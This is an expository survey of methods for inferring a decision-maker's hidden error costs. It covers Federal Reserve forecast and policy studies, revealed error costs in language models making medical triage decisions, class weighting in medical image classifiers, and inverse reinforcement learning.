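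Considered alone, the unemployment forecasts after 1984 implied that the Federal Reserve treated under-predicting unemployment as about 2.3 times as bad as over-predicting it. When Caunedo and colleagues allowed unemployment errors to interact with growth and inflation errors, their asymmetry measure, which is 0 for symmetric loss, fell from 0.40 to 0.04. They conclude that, with these interactions included, the Federal Reserve treated the two kinds of unemployment error almost equally.

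Part of that drop may come from how the joint loss function is calculated. It compares each error with the combined size of all three, and unemployment errors one quarter ahead are usually much smaller than growth errors. The standard error fell from 0.12 to 0.01, about as sharply as the estimate, so the asymmetry remained statistically significant.

Their result for inflation comes instead from adding a second break in 1984, when inflation had come down and the US economy entered a long calm period known as the Great Moderation. After that date the inflation forecasts showed no clear asymmetry, whether or not the model let the errors interact. The asymmetry before Volcker remained in both cases. Caunedo and colleagues therefore attribute most of Capistrán Carmona's result for the later period to the few years in which Volcker was bringing inflation down. Their sample also includes 13 years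 that his did not, which could account for some of the difference.

Pierdzioch, Rülke and Tillmann (2016), in *Using Forecasts to Uncover the Loss Function of Federal Open Market Committee*, used forecasts by individual committee members rather than by staff. The errors implied that members considered it worse to under-predict inflation or unemployment than to over-predict it, and the reverse for growth. This is consistent with policymakers preparing for bad news. But allowing for asymmetric loss made the forecasts look more rational only for some variables and groups of members.

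### Projections that describe aims

Since 2009, committee members have also published projections of inflation and unemployment, along with long-run values for both. Kocherlakota (2025), in *Asymmetries in federal reserve objectives*, used these projections instead of forecast errors to study the members' preferences. Members assume that the committee will follow the policy they consider appropriate, so their projections describe what they are aiming for, as Kocherlakota (2023) explains in *The asymmetric Federal Reserve objective*.

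He compared them with a rule that the Norwegian central banker Jan Qvigstad proposed in 2006. If a bank expects inflation to be too low and unemployment too high two years from now, lower interest rates would improve both. A bank that dislikes overshooting and undershooting its targets equally should therefore never plan for that combination or its opposite.

Under Ben Bernanke, every median projection from 2009 combined low inflation with high unemployment. Under Janet Yellen, the projections often combined high inflation with low unemployment, and under Jerome Powell they showed each combination at different times. Kocherlakota concludes that policymakers see extra costs in high inflation and extra benefits in low unemployment, and that the balance between the two shifts. Changes in membership can't fully explain the pattern, because almost all of the 11 people who served under both Bernanke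 and Yellen made both kinds of projection.

There are plausible reasons for both preferences. Bernanke worried that if the public came to expect high inflation, bringing it down would take a severe recession. Other officials argued that very low unemployment helps people who normally struggle to find work. But a theory with two opposing preferences can explain a departure from Qvigstad's rule in either direction, so the projections are only a weak test of that theory.

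### Working back from interest rates

A second way to infer the bank's preferences is to ask what objective would make its interest-rate decisions optimal. Dennis (2006), in *The policy preferences of the US Federal Reserve*, assumed that in each period the bank tries to keep down the current and future values of

$$(\pi-\pi^{*})^2 + \lambda y^2 + \nu(\Delta i)^2.$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^{*}$ is the target, $y$ is the gap between output and its sustainable level, and $\Delta i$ is the change in the interest rate. The weights $\lambda$ and $\nu$ show how much the bank cares about output and about keeping interest rates steady, relative to inflation.

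This method needs a model of the economy, because interpreting an interest-rate decision requires knowing what effects the bank expects it to have. In Dennis's model, higher real interest rates reduce output, and lower output gradually reduces inflation. Given a target and a set of weights, an analyst can use the model to calculate the best interest rate for each situation. Dennis estimated the target and weights that best fit the data, together with the model's other parameters.

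With weights that economists often assume, the optimal policy would immediately raise interest rates by about 2.6 points in response to a 1-point rise in expected inflation. From 1982 to 2000, the Federal Reserve's average immediate response was about 0.5 points. It kept moving rates in the same direction afterwards, so the eventual responses to a lasting rise are closer, at about 3.2 points for the optimal policy and 2.5 points for the Federal Reserve.

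Dennis attributes this slow response to a strong preference for steady interest rates. He also estimates an inflation target of about 1.4% since Volcker and finds no significant weight on output. But caution can come from beliefs as well as preferences. A central bank that is unsure how strongly interest rates affect the economy may sensibly move them in small steps, even if it does not mind large changes.

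The inferred inflation target also depends on how it is estimated. The abstract of another version, *The Policy Preferences of the U.S. Federal Reserve* (2004), gives a target of 2.0% under Volcker and Greenspan and 5.9% under the two chairmen before them. *Estimating the Revealed Inflation Target*, which allows the target to change over time, puts it near 3% in the early 1980s and between 3% and 4% later in the decade.

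Dennis assumed that the Federal Reserve weighed misses above and below its targets equally, but others have looked for asymmetry in its interest-rate decisions. In a 2004 working paper, Paolo Surico found asymmetry only before 1979, when the bank responded more strongly to output below its target than above it. He estimates that this added 1.11 percentage points to average inflation. Dolado, María-Dolores and Ruge-Murcia found that a rule with uneven responses described policy after 1983 but not before 1979. Asymmetric preferences can produce such a rule, but so can an economy in which inflation responds unevenly to output.

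### Listening to the committee

Shapiro and Wilson (2021), in *Taking the Fed at its Word*, avoided modelling the economy by studying what committee members said in private meetings. They assumed that members speak more negatively when conditions are further from what they want. They scored each speaker at each meeting from 2000 to 2011 by subtracting the share of positive words from the share of negative ones, using existing word lists for financial texts. They then related this score to the staff's latest inflation forecasts.

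In the simplest version, the score depends on inflation and its square:

$$N = c + \theta\pi + \delta\pi^2.$$

If $\delta$ is positive, the curve is U-shaped and lowest at $\pi^{*}=-\theta/(2\delta)$, which Shapiro and Wilson interpret as the inflation target. The simplest estimate was about 1.25%, and most others were close to 1.5%. Tone also improved with output growth and rising share prices, but not clearly with lower unemployment.

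Word counts are a crude measure of what people want. When research assistants rated how negative each speaker was in a sample of the transcripts, their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the word-based scores. But Shapiro and Wilson have better evidence for the target than this correlation suggests. Their method gave an estimate close to 1.5% for members who had explicitly favoured that target, and close to 2% for those who had favoured 2%. The committee announced an official target of 2% in January 2012, and the method gave 2.0% when applied to minutes from 2012 to 2019.

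Shapiro and Wilson also found that tone worsened faster as inflation fell below the target than as it rose above it, the opposite of Capistrán Carmona's result for the years after Volcker's appointment. The difference may reflect a real change, since by the 2000s the Federal Reserve was worried about falling prices and about interest rates reaching zero. It could also reflect the 2008 financial crisis, when inflation was low and members had many other reasons to be gloomy. Shapiro and Wilson adjust for growth and financial conditions, but that may not capture all of those reasons.

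### How well do the answers fit together?

The studies give quite different answers about which kind of inflation miss the bank considered worse.

| Study | Evidence | Years | Worse inflation miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capistrán Carmona | Staff forecast errors | 1969–1979 | Too low |
| Capistrán Carmona | Staff forecast errors | 1979–1998 | Too high |
| Caunedo and colleagues | Staff forecast errors | 1967–1979 | Too low |
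| Caunedo and colleagues | Staff forecast errors | 1984–2011 | No clear difference |
| Shapiro and Wilson | Tone of meetings | 2000–2011 | Too low |
| Kocherlakota | Published projections | 2009–2022 | Too high |

There is more agreement about the inflation target, at least between Dennis's estimate of 1.4% and Shapiro and Wilson's estimate of 1.5%. Both studies also find little sign that the Federal Reserve cared directly about spare capacity in the economy. But they cover different years and use different measures of inflation, and other estimates based on interest rates are much higher. Forecast errors can't settle what the target was, because Capistrán Carmona's method treats each forecast as the target.

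An estimate of the target also depends on whether the analyst assumes the bank dislikes overshooting more than undershooting. Suppose inflation averages 1.5%. The bank may have a target of 1.5% and dislike misses in either direction equally, or it may have a target of 2% and aim half a point lower to avoid overshooting. To tell these apart, an analyst would need to see whether the bank aimed lower when inflation became more uncertain.

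The same problem affects Kocherlakota's result for the Bernanke years. He measures inflation against 2%, which was the median long-run projection at every meeting. If members were really aiming for 1.5%, a projection of 1.7% would be slightly too high, and that projection together with high unemployment would satisfy Qvigstad's rule.

### Was the bank cautious or slow to learn?

The main alternative explanation to asymmetric preferences is that the staff misunderstood the economy. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists thought unemployment could fall further than it could before inflation started to rise, which would have made inflation forecasts too low. In the 1990s they made the opposite mistake. Faster productivity growth allowed unemployment to fall further without causing inflation, but the data were slow to show it, so the Federal Reserve kept expecting a rise in inflation that didn't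 happen.

Capistrán Carmona replies that the biases lasted too long for this explanation. Staff who disliked over-predicting inflation could have looked at their past errors and lowered their forecasts. He also argues that learning can't explain why the bias changed direction suddenly in 1979. In his example, a forecaster learning the average inflation rate starts with a bad estimate, but the estimate improves as data come in and the bias disappears.

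That example assumes the average stays the same. If the average keeps moving, a forecaster can lag behind it the whole time. Suppose inflation falls by 0.1 points every quarter, and each quarter the forecaster corrects a fifth of its latest error. Its forecasts will settle at 0.5 points too high, because a fifth of that error is 0.1 points, the same as the quarterly fall in inflation. If inflation were rising at the same rate, they would settle at 0.5 points too low. Such a forecaster would under-predict inflation in the 1970s and over-predict it during Volcker's disinflation, even if it cared equally about both kinds of error.

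Such a forecaster would be making poor use of its errors if it knew the trend would continue, but the staff couldn't know when inflation would stop falling. Caunedo and colleagues found that the asymmetry had largely gone after 1984, which fits this explanation better than a lasting change in preferences under Volcker. They themselves suggest that inflation may simply have fallen faster than the staff expected.

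The evidence for the 1970s is harder to interpret. Some economists argue that the Federal Reserve didn't respond strongly enough to inflation before Volcker. Athanasios Orphanides argues that it responded in much the same way before and after, and that it set policy badly because the data available at the time were misleading. Caunedo and colleagues think the forecast bias reflects the bank's preferences, but inflation rose for much of the decade, and forecasters who were slow to recognize this would have made errors in the same direction.

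### Whose objective, and whose outcome?

Capistrán Carmona models the Federal Reserve as one decision-maker, but the staff write the Green Book and the committee sets interest rates. The staff may want to avoid embarrassment, or may lean towards high inflation forecasts because they think the committee needs a warning. Pierdzioch and colleagues found asymmetry in the same direction in committee members' own forecasts, which makes it less likely that the staff alone were responsible. They also suggest that the members and staff may differ in accuracy partly because they have different preferences.

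A committee might also want forecasts that describe a bad scenario instead of the most likely one. In 2012, Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent argued that policymakers who don't trust their model may sensibly plan for the worst case it could be missing. The policymakers' forecasts would then be biased, but the bias would reflect both how much they distrust the model and how much they dislike inflation.

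The bank's influence over inflation also makes its forecast errors harder to interpret. Green Book forecasts assume a path for interest rates. If the staff forecast high inflation and the committee responds by raising rates above that path, inflation may come in lower than forecast. The error will then count as an over-prediction, even though the forecast could have been right for the policy it assumed.

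Successful policy can also hide how the economy works. Suppose rising oil prices cause inflation, but the bank always raises interest rates by just enough to offset the effect. Oil prices will then seem to have no effect on inflation. This makes it hard to infer the bank's preferences from its interest rates, because doing so requires knowing what would have happened under a different policy.

Interest rates usually take more than a year to affect inflation, but Capistrán Carmona found that inflation forecasts after 1979 were too high by about 0.3 points for the current quarter and 0.5 points one quarter ahead. Because of that lag, the committee's response to the forecasts can't explain much of these errors, and neither can his own theory that the bank steers inflation below its target. He acknowledges that his forecasts cover a shorter period than the theory calls for, and he left the current-quarter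 forecasts out of his main estimate because their asymmetry differed from the rest. At these short horizons, it is more likely that the staff deliberately shaded their forecasts upwards or expected more inflation than occurred.

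## What costs do AI models assign to their different errors?

Researchers studying the Federal Reserve had to infer its priorities without knowing what its officials privately expected. AI models are easier to study in this respect because a researcher can ask a language model for the probability that a patient is ill, then describe the same patient in a fresh conversation and ask for a decision. Many classifiers also output a probability with every prediction. From the probability and the decision, an analyst can estimate how a model weighs one kind of error against another.

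### Fitting costs to a language model's decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Khurram Yamin, Jingjing Tang, Eric Horvitz and Bryan Wilder estimated the costs that models assign to errors in medical diagnosis. They described a patient to a model and asked how likely the patient was to have a particular condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then looked for the costs that best explained the model's decisions, given the probabilities it had stated.

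Their loss function has three costs: $c_{FP}$ for a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ for a miss and $c_D$ for deferring, whether or not the patient is ill. A correct diagnosis costs nothing. If the model puts the chance of illness at $p$, the expected costs of its three options are

$$L_{\text{ill}} = (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad L_{\text{not ill}} = p\,c_{FN}, \qquad L_{\text{defer}} = c_D.$$

Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. A perfect optimizer would rule out the illness when its probability was below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. The option to defer turns the single threshold for a yes-or-no decision into two.

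Real models don't switch so sharply, so the researchers allowed for random slips. They used the multinomial logit, a standard formula in economics for choices among a few options:

$$\Pr(a \mid p) = \frac{\exp(-L_a/\beta)}{\exp(-L_{\text{ill}}/\beta)+\exp(-L_{\text{not ill}}/\beta)+\exp(-L_{\text{defer}}/\beta)}.$$

Options with lower expected cost are more likely, and $\beta$ sets how random the choices are. In the example, when a patient has a 30% chance of illness, the expected cost is 0.7 for diagnosing the illness, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. With $\beta=1$, the model would diagnose the illness about 35% of the time, rule it out 21% of the time and defer 43% of the time. The fitted costs are those that make the observed decisions most probable.

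Doubling all three costs and doubling $\beta$ leaves every probability in this formula unchanged. The decisions therefore show only how large the costs are relative to the randomness. If the costs in the example were ten times as high and $\beta$ stayed at 1, the model would defer 88% of the time instead of 43%. The researchers fixed $\beta$ at 1 and reported the cost of a miss and the cost of deferring, each divided by the cost of a false alarm.

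The tests covered four conditions: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Data for the first two came from hospital records and a US health survey. For the other two, clinicians had specified how symptoms and conditions are related. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025.

### Fitted costs and self-reported costs

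The researchers tested how well the fitted costs described each model by counting how often it made the lowest-cost decision for a patient. They also asked each model what the costs should be, first in general and then for particular patients, and repeated the count with those answers.

| Model | Fitted costs | Self-reported costs, in general | Self-reported costs, for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
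| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 28% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73% | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 60% |

The fitted costs matched between 61% and 82% of decisions, while the self-reported costs matched between 24% and 60%. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the self-reported costs matched fewer decisions than picking one of the three options at random would. The models tended to report a higher cost for misses, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied.

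This comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to explain these same decisions. They also told the model that it was helping to design a clinical decision support system and asked what the relative costs "should be". A doctor could give a sensible answer to that question and still practise differently. The results are good evidence that a model's stated ideals are a poor guide to its decisions, but weaker evidence that it can't describe how it decides.

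### Models that almost always defer

The highest match was for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, where the fitted costs matched 98.6% of its decisions and its self-reported costs matched none. This is probably because it deferred on almost every patient. The researchers found that some models did this, which pushed the fitted cost of deferring close to zero. A cost near zero predicts deferral for nearly every patient, while a high self-reported cost of deferring gives the wrong prediction for nearly all of them.

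We can infer little from a near-perfect match of this kind about how the model weighs a miss against a false alarm. Suppose a model defers on every patient, and its estimates of the probability of illness range from 5% to 95%. At 95%, deferring must be no more than 5% as bad as a false alarm, since diagnosing the illness would be a false alarm 5% of the time. At 5%, deferring must be no more than 5% as bad as a miss, since ruling the illness out would miss it 5% of the time. Deferring can meet both limits whether a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm or equally bad.

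Diabetes has a large effect on the overall results. Without it, the average match for the fitted costs falls to between 57% and 77%. Self-reported costs still do much worse for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the gap shrinks, with fitted costs matching 73% of decisions and self-reported costs matching 65%. For Llama it reverses, with the fitted costs matching 57% and the costs it reported for particular patients matching 67%. Self-reported costs can match more decisions because the fitting procedure finds costs that make the decisions probable, which isn't quite the same as maximizing the number of exact matches. A more demanding test would compare the fitted costs with a rule that always predicts the model's most common decision.

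It is also unclear how much we can infer about costs from a deferral. The prompt contained two questions, first whether the model could make a decision, and then what it would decide if it had to. It didn't offer deferral as a third option beside the two diagnoses. A "no" to the first question may therefore reflect only the quality of the evidence, and not the cost of sending the patient for more tests. An analyst could avoid this problem by estimating costs from the answers to the second question, which the model gives even when it answers "no" to the first.

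Adding a probability to the prompt made the models defer much less, even when it was the model's own estimate from the earlier conversation and so gave it no new information about the patient. The fitted cost of deferring therefore rose, and the fitted costs now matched between 85% and 100% of decisions, except for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes. Its match fell from 98.6% to 72%, as one would expect if it had stopped giving nearly every patient the same answer. Because a model's apparent costs can change this much when the prompt repeats its own estimate, they describe how it responds to a particular prompt and may not carry over to another.

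### Can stated probabilities stand in for beliefs?

The fitted costs depend on the probabilities a model states, so if it acts on a different estimate of the risk, the calculation will attribute the difference to its costs. When the researchers added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10%, the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five separate estimates for each patient changed it by less than 2%. These checks cover random misreporting, but they would not detect a model that consistently stated a lower risk than the one it acted on.

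A companion paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), tests the link between probabilities and decisions more directly. The researchers predicted whether each patient was ill, first from the model's stated probability and then from both the probability and the decision. If the stated probability contained everything the model had worked out about the patient, adding the decision shouldn't improve the prediction. It did, though only slightly for the strongest models, so the decisions reflected information that the stated probabilities left out.

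Newer models do better still. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. The models had to decide who should get a test for kidney disease, identify the werewolf in a game of hidden roles and predict the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers about a case depended on a single number, the model's degree of belief, and tested whether they could infer it from some answers and use it to predict the others. This worked well for the best models, and one stated probability was enough to recover over 90% of the predictive power.

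*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly reports that when language models chose whether to attempt tasks for profit, their choices were approximately rational given their stated chances of success. Stated probabilities therefore seem to be a reasonable basis for estimating costs for strong models, but an analyst would need to check the probabilities that weaker models state before using them.

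### Telling a model which costs to use

If fitted costs describe something stable, instructions should change them predictably. Yamin, Tang, Horvitz and Wilder specified costs for misses, false alarms and deferrals in the prompt, then fitted costs to the new decisions. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the specified ones, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, while Llama was the most likely to overshoot it. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning most often fell short. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 25% of settings with minimal reasoning and in 12.5% even with high reasoning. DeepSeek R1's ratios moved the wrong way more often than any other model's.

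The researchers then tried to predict how much these instructions would help in each setting by calculating how far the total cost of a model's errors would fall if it kept its stated probabilities and adopted the specified costs exactly. The correlation between these predictions and the actual reductions was 0.56, so the fitted costs gave a useful but rough indication of where instructions would help most. When the researchers replaced the specified costs with those fitted to the model's new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.91, but this calculation used the new decisions to help predict their own results. The higher correlation mainly shows that the logit formula still described the models well after the instructions had changed their behaviour.

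The result was different when the researchers tried to correct the models' probabilities by putting a reference probability, calculated from the patient data or the clinicians' specifications, into the prompt. They predicted the improvement by assuming that each model would adopt the new probability and keep its old costs. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, so the reference probabilities tended, if anything, to help slightly less where they were expected to help more. When the researchers also allowed the costs to change, the correlation rose to 0.75, although this figure is partly circular too. The instruction was meant to correct the models' beliefs, but it also made them less willing to defer. An auditor therefore can't assume that changing one part of a prompt changes only the matching part of the model's decision rule.

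Older and weaker models may account for some of this inconsistency. Smolin and Wilder gave their models the same decision in three equivalent forms. One stated the probability at which the model should act, another stated how much worse a miss was than a false alarm, and the third described a bet. For example, acting at a probability of 10% is equivalent to treating a miss as 9 times as bad as a false alarm, or to accepting a bet that wins 9 points or loses 1. The instructed thresholds ranged from 5% to 33%.

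They then estimated the probability at which each model actually switched from one decision to the other. Of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, followed the instructions most closely, and the form of the question made little difference to its threshold. The two weaker models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, followed the instructions less closely, and their thresholds varied with the form of the question. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet. For such a model, an analyst who saw only the bets would infer a higher cost for false alarms than an analyst who saw only the prompts with stated costs.

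When a model follows instructions about error costs, it is easier to attribute its errors to the people who wrote the instructions. But this doesn't show which costs the model applies when nobody specifies any.

### How class weights show up in probabilities

Penalizing some errors more than others can also affect the probabilities that a classifier reports. Developers who want a classifier to avoid misses often use class weighting, which makes the loss function penalize errors on positive cases more heavily. Caplin, Martin and Marx worked out how this distorts the reported probabilities in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022).

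Suppose the true chance of pneumonia given an X-ray is $p$, and the classifier reports $a$. The usual loss for such classifiers is $-\log a$ if the patient has pneumonia and $-\log(1-a)$ otherwise. If developers multiply the first of these by a weight $w$, the expected loss is

$$-w\,p\log a - (1-p)\log(1-a).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives the best report:

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = w \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

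The weight therefore multiplies the odds. With equal weights ($w=1$), the classifier does best by reporting the true probability. With a weight of 99, a true probability of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) becomes even odds, so the classifier reports 50%. It reports a true probability of 10% as about 92%.

An observer can reverse this calculation to find the weight. Suppose only 1% of the X-rays that a classifier rates as 50% likely to show pneumonia actually do. The reported odds are 1 to 1 and the observed odds are 1 to 99, so the implied weight is 99. The observer needs only the classifier's reported probabilities and the correct diagnoses.

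Caplin, Martin and Marx tested the formula on 112,120 chest X-rays, using weights of 1, 9 and 99. With equal weights, the reported probabilities closely matched how often pneumonia occurred. With the higher weights, the probabilities were far too high, by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts, and reversing the formula made them accurate. The researchers already knew the weights, but the close fit suggests that an auditor who didn't know them could have recovered them. Autor and colleagues compare this sort of exercise to inverse reinforcement learning.

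Caplin and his co-authors averaged the output of 80 trained networks for each X-ray, which they think probably explains why the corrected probabilities were so accurate. A single network, by contrast, is often overconfident, so its high probabilities are too high and its low ones too low. An auditor can check for this by calculating the implied weight separately for high and low predictions, because a class weight multiplies all the odds by the same amount, while overconfidence raises high odds and lowers low ones.

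Even a constant multiplier has more than one possible cause. Instead of changing the loss function, developers could have trained the classifier on extra copies of the pneumonia X-rays, which Caplin and colleagues show can distort the probabilities in the same way. The classifier may also be used in a place where the disease is rarer. If it learned to report accurate probabilities where 10% of patients were ill, and was then used at a hospital where only 1% were, it would overstate the odds by a factor of 11. An auditor who tested it only at that hospital could mistake this error for the effect of a class weight.

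Developers often choose class weights to compensate for how rare a disease is, so a weight of 99 doesn't show that anyone thought a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An influential pneumonia classifier used a weight of roughly this size because only about 1% of its X-rays showed the disease.

### Why a system may do badly on its own training objective

Although class weights show up clearly in a classifier's output, a classifier does not always do best on the loss it learned from. Autor and colleagues found that unweighted training gave better results for pneumonia, even when a miss counted 99 times as much. They found the same pattern for other diseases and in ordinary photographs.

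For the X-rays, they used 91,324 images, each with a single label, such as one disease or no finding. They also used two standard collections of small photographs, where they gave the extra weight to the class that was hardest for the model. For all three datasets, they again compared models trained with a 99-to-1 weight against unweighted models whose odds they multiplied afterwards. The table shows the average loss over five runs, calculated with the 99-to-1 weight for both kinds of model.

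| Class with extra weight | Weighted training | Unweighted training, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats, among 10 classes of photograph | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
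| Maple trees, among 100 classes | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

For every condition except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted ones. The effect on final diagnoses was smaller. Classifications of pneumonia improved by about 6% on a measure that gave the same extra weight to pneumonia, but classifications of cardiomegaly and infiltration didn't improve on average.

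Under the odds formula, a heavy weight can reduce how much a classifier gains by learning to tell patients apart. With a weight of 99, the best report rises only from 92% to 99% as the true chance of pneumonia rises from 10% to 50%. At very low probabilities the effect reverses, and the best report rises from 9% to 50% as the true chance rises from 0.1% to 1%. Autor and colleagues therefore accept that weighted training might work better on some easy tasks.

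Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, had earlier tested whether classifiers score best on the loss used to train them. They trained pneumonia classifiers with pneumonia weighted about 2.3, 9 and 99 to 1, corrected the probabilities for each weight, and scored every classifier on all three losses. The classifier trained with the lowest weight did best on all three. The result was statistically clear ($p=0.0014$), but on the 99-to-1 loss that classifier beat the one trained for it by only about 0.4%. Autor and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in their experiments because their models had to choose among many classes instead of two.

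Poor performance on an objective doesn't show that developers trained the system on a different one. In these experiments, a pneumonia classifier trained on a loss that weights misses 99 to 1 scored worse on that loss than one that wasn't. An auditor who compared the two scores could wrongly conclude that the developers of the worse-scoring classifier had trained it on something else, such as plain accuracy.

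How a classifier reports what it has learned reveals more about its error weights than how much it has learned, but it can still mislead an auditor about the training. Without the later adjustment, Autor and colleagues' unweighted classifiers did worse on the 99-to-1 loss than the weighted ones, and an auditor could have told the two apart by comparing reported probabilities with observed frequencies. After the adjustment, the same comparison would imply a weight of about 99 for both. That would correctly describe the trade-off in each system's output, but the auditor would need access to the code or the developers' records to find out whether the trade-off came from the training loss or a later adjustment.

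## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward from imperfect behaviour?

Researchers developed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for systems that make a series of decisions, each of which changes what they can do later. A chess program may give up a bishop to win the game twenty moves later, and an observer who judged that move alone would count it as a mistake. An analyst can study a diagnostic model's decisions separately, because diagnosing one patient has no effect on the next patient's illness.

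They usually describe the task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the two together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent tries to maximize the total

$$R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2)+\dots,$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy, while IRL starts with a policy, or examples of one in use, and looks for the reward.

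### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards would make a given policy optimal, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Let $V(s)$ be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. The agent receives the current state's reward whatever it does, so its action $a^{*}$ is optimal if the states it leads to are on average at least as valuable as those any other action $a$ leads to:

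$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a^{*})\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Each action the agent could have taken but didn't limits the possible rewards, much as each triage decision limited the possible cost ratios.

These limits can leave many rewards possible. Suppose a robot in a hallway can either stay there or move permanently to the kitchen, and it always moves. This implies only that the kitchen's reward is at least as high as the hallway's. Rewards of 0 for the hallway and 1 for the kitchen fit, and so do 3 and 300. Rewards of 0 for both also fit, because the robot then loses nothing by moving. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal in every task, so it fits any behaviour without explaining it.

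Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring some rewards over others. They looked for the reward under which the observed actions are better than the next-best ones by the widest margin, and they favoured rewards that are zero in most states. These preferences produce a single answer, but that answer depends on the preferences as well as on the behaviour.

Copying an expert's behaviour may not require recovering the right reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assumed that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might include speed and distance from other cars. If a learner's policy produces the same average total of each feature as the expert's, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are. They proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs almost as well as the expert, but it may never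 recover the weights, which an auditor wants to know.

Assuming perfect optimization also makes the method fragile. Suppose the robot stays in the hallway on one visit out of 100. Staying and going can both be optimal only if the two rooms have equal rewards, so one mistake cancels what the other 99 visits seemed to show.

### Allowing for slips

Most later methods therefore allow for mistakes with the logit formula that Yamin and colleagues used for medical diagnoses, putting long-run value in place of immediate cost. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. The resulting *noisy-choice model* is

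$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\beta\big)},$$

where $\beta$ is the noise scale. Each extra $\beta$ of value multiplies an action's odds by about 2.7, so mistakes become exponentially rarer as they become more costly.

Suppose an agent picks A over B 88% of the time, and nothing else depends on the choice. The odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. The reward for A is therefore higher than the reward for B by about $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the noise scale. The gap is about 2 if $\beta$ is 1, but about 1 if $\beta$ is 0.5, because a less noisy agent needs a smaller difference in reward to choose A as often.

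The agent's mistakes make this measurement possible. If it had picked A every time, any sufficiently large gap would fit the data, and the analyst would learn only that A was better. Because the agent chose the other option 12% of the time, the analyst can estimate how much better A was, relative to the noise. With 100 choices and a noise scale of 1, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.4 to 2.6.

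The model's predictions can also be tested. Suppose the same agent, with a noise scale of 1, also picks B over C 88% of the time. The reward gap between A and C should then be about 4, and the agent should pick A over C about 98% of the time. If it still picks C 12% of the time, its mistakes are not becoming rarer as the reward gap grows. Such an agent may be choosing at random a fixed share of the time, and the noisy-choice formula would give misleading rewards.

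### Keeping several candidate rewards

Even with noise in the model, many rewards can fit the same behaviour fairly well. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir therefore calculated a probability for each possible reward instead of choosing one. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities that reflects what seemed plausible before observing the behaviour. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of rewards that made the observed actions likely and lowers that of the others, which gives the *posterior*.

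Suppose the noise scale is 1 and the analyst considers reward gaps of 0, 1 and 2 between A and B equally likely. If the agent picks A in 8 out of 10 choices, the posterior probabilities of these gaps are about 8%, 49% and 43%. The analyst can be fairly sure that the agent isn't indifferent, but can't tell whether the gap is 1 or 2.

Suppose the agent keeps picking A 80% of the time. After 1,000 choices, the analyst's probability that the gap is 1 is above 99.99%. But with a noise scale of 1, an agent that picks A 80% of the time has a gap of about 1.4, which was not one of the candidates. More data made the analyst almost certain of the nearest wrong answer because Bayes' rule divides probability only among the rewards the analyst included.

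Bayesian IRL can also be slow. To test a candidate reward, the analyst must work out how valuable each action would be under it, and the search may involve thousands of candidates. Calculating rewards from values is much easier, because the reward in a state is that state's value minus the discounted value of what follows. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this in ValueWalk, a method that searches over values and calculates the rewards from them.

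### Allowing for bad planning

Some mistakes happen every time even though they lose a lot of reward. Suppose a delivery robot can collect a parcel worth 1 in the next street or a parcel worth 3 three streets away, and it always collects the near one. Using the noisy-choice model with little discounting, we would conclude that the robot values the near parcel more. But the robot may plan only one street ahead and never compare the two.

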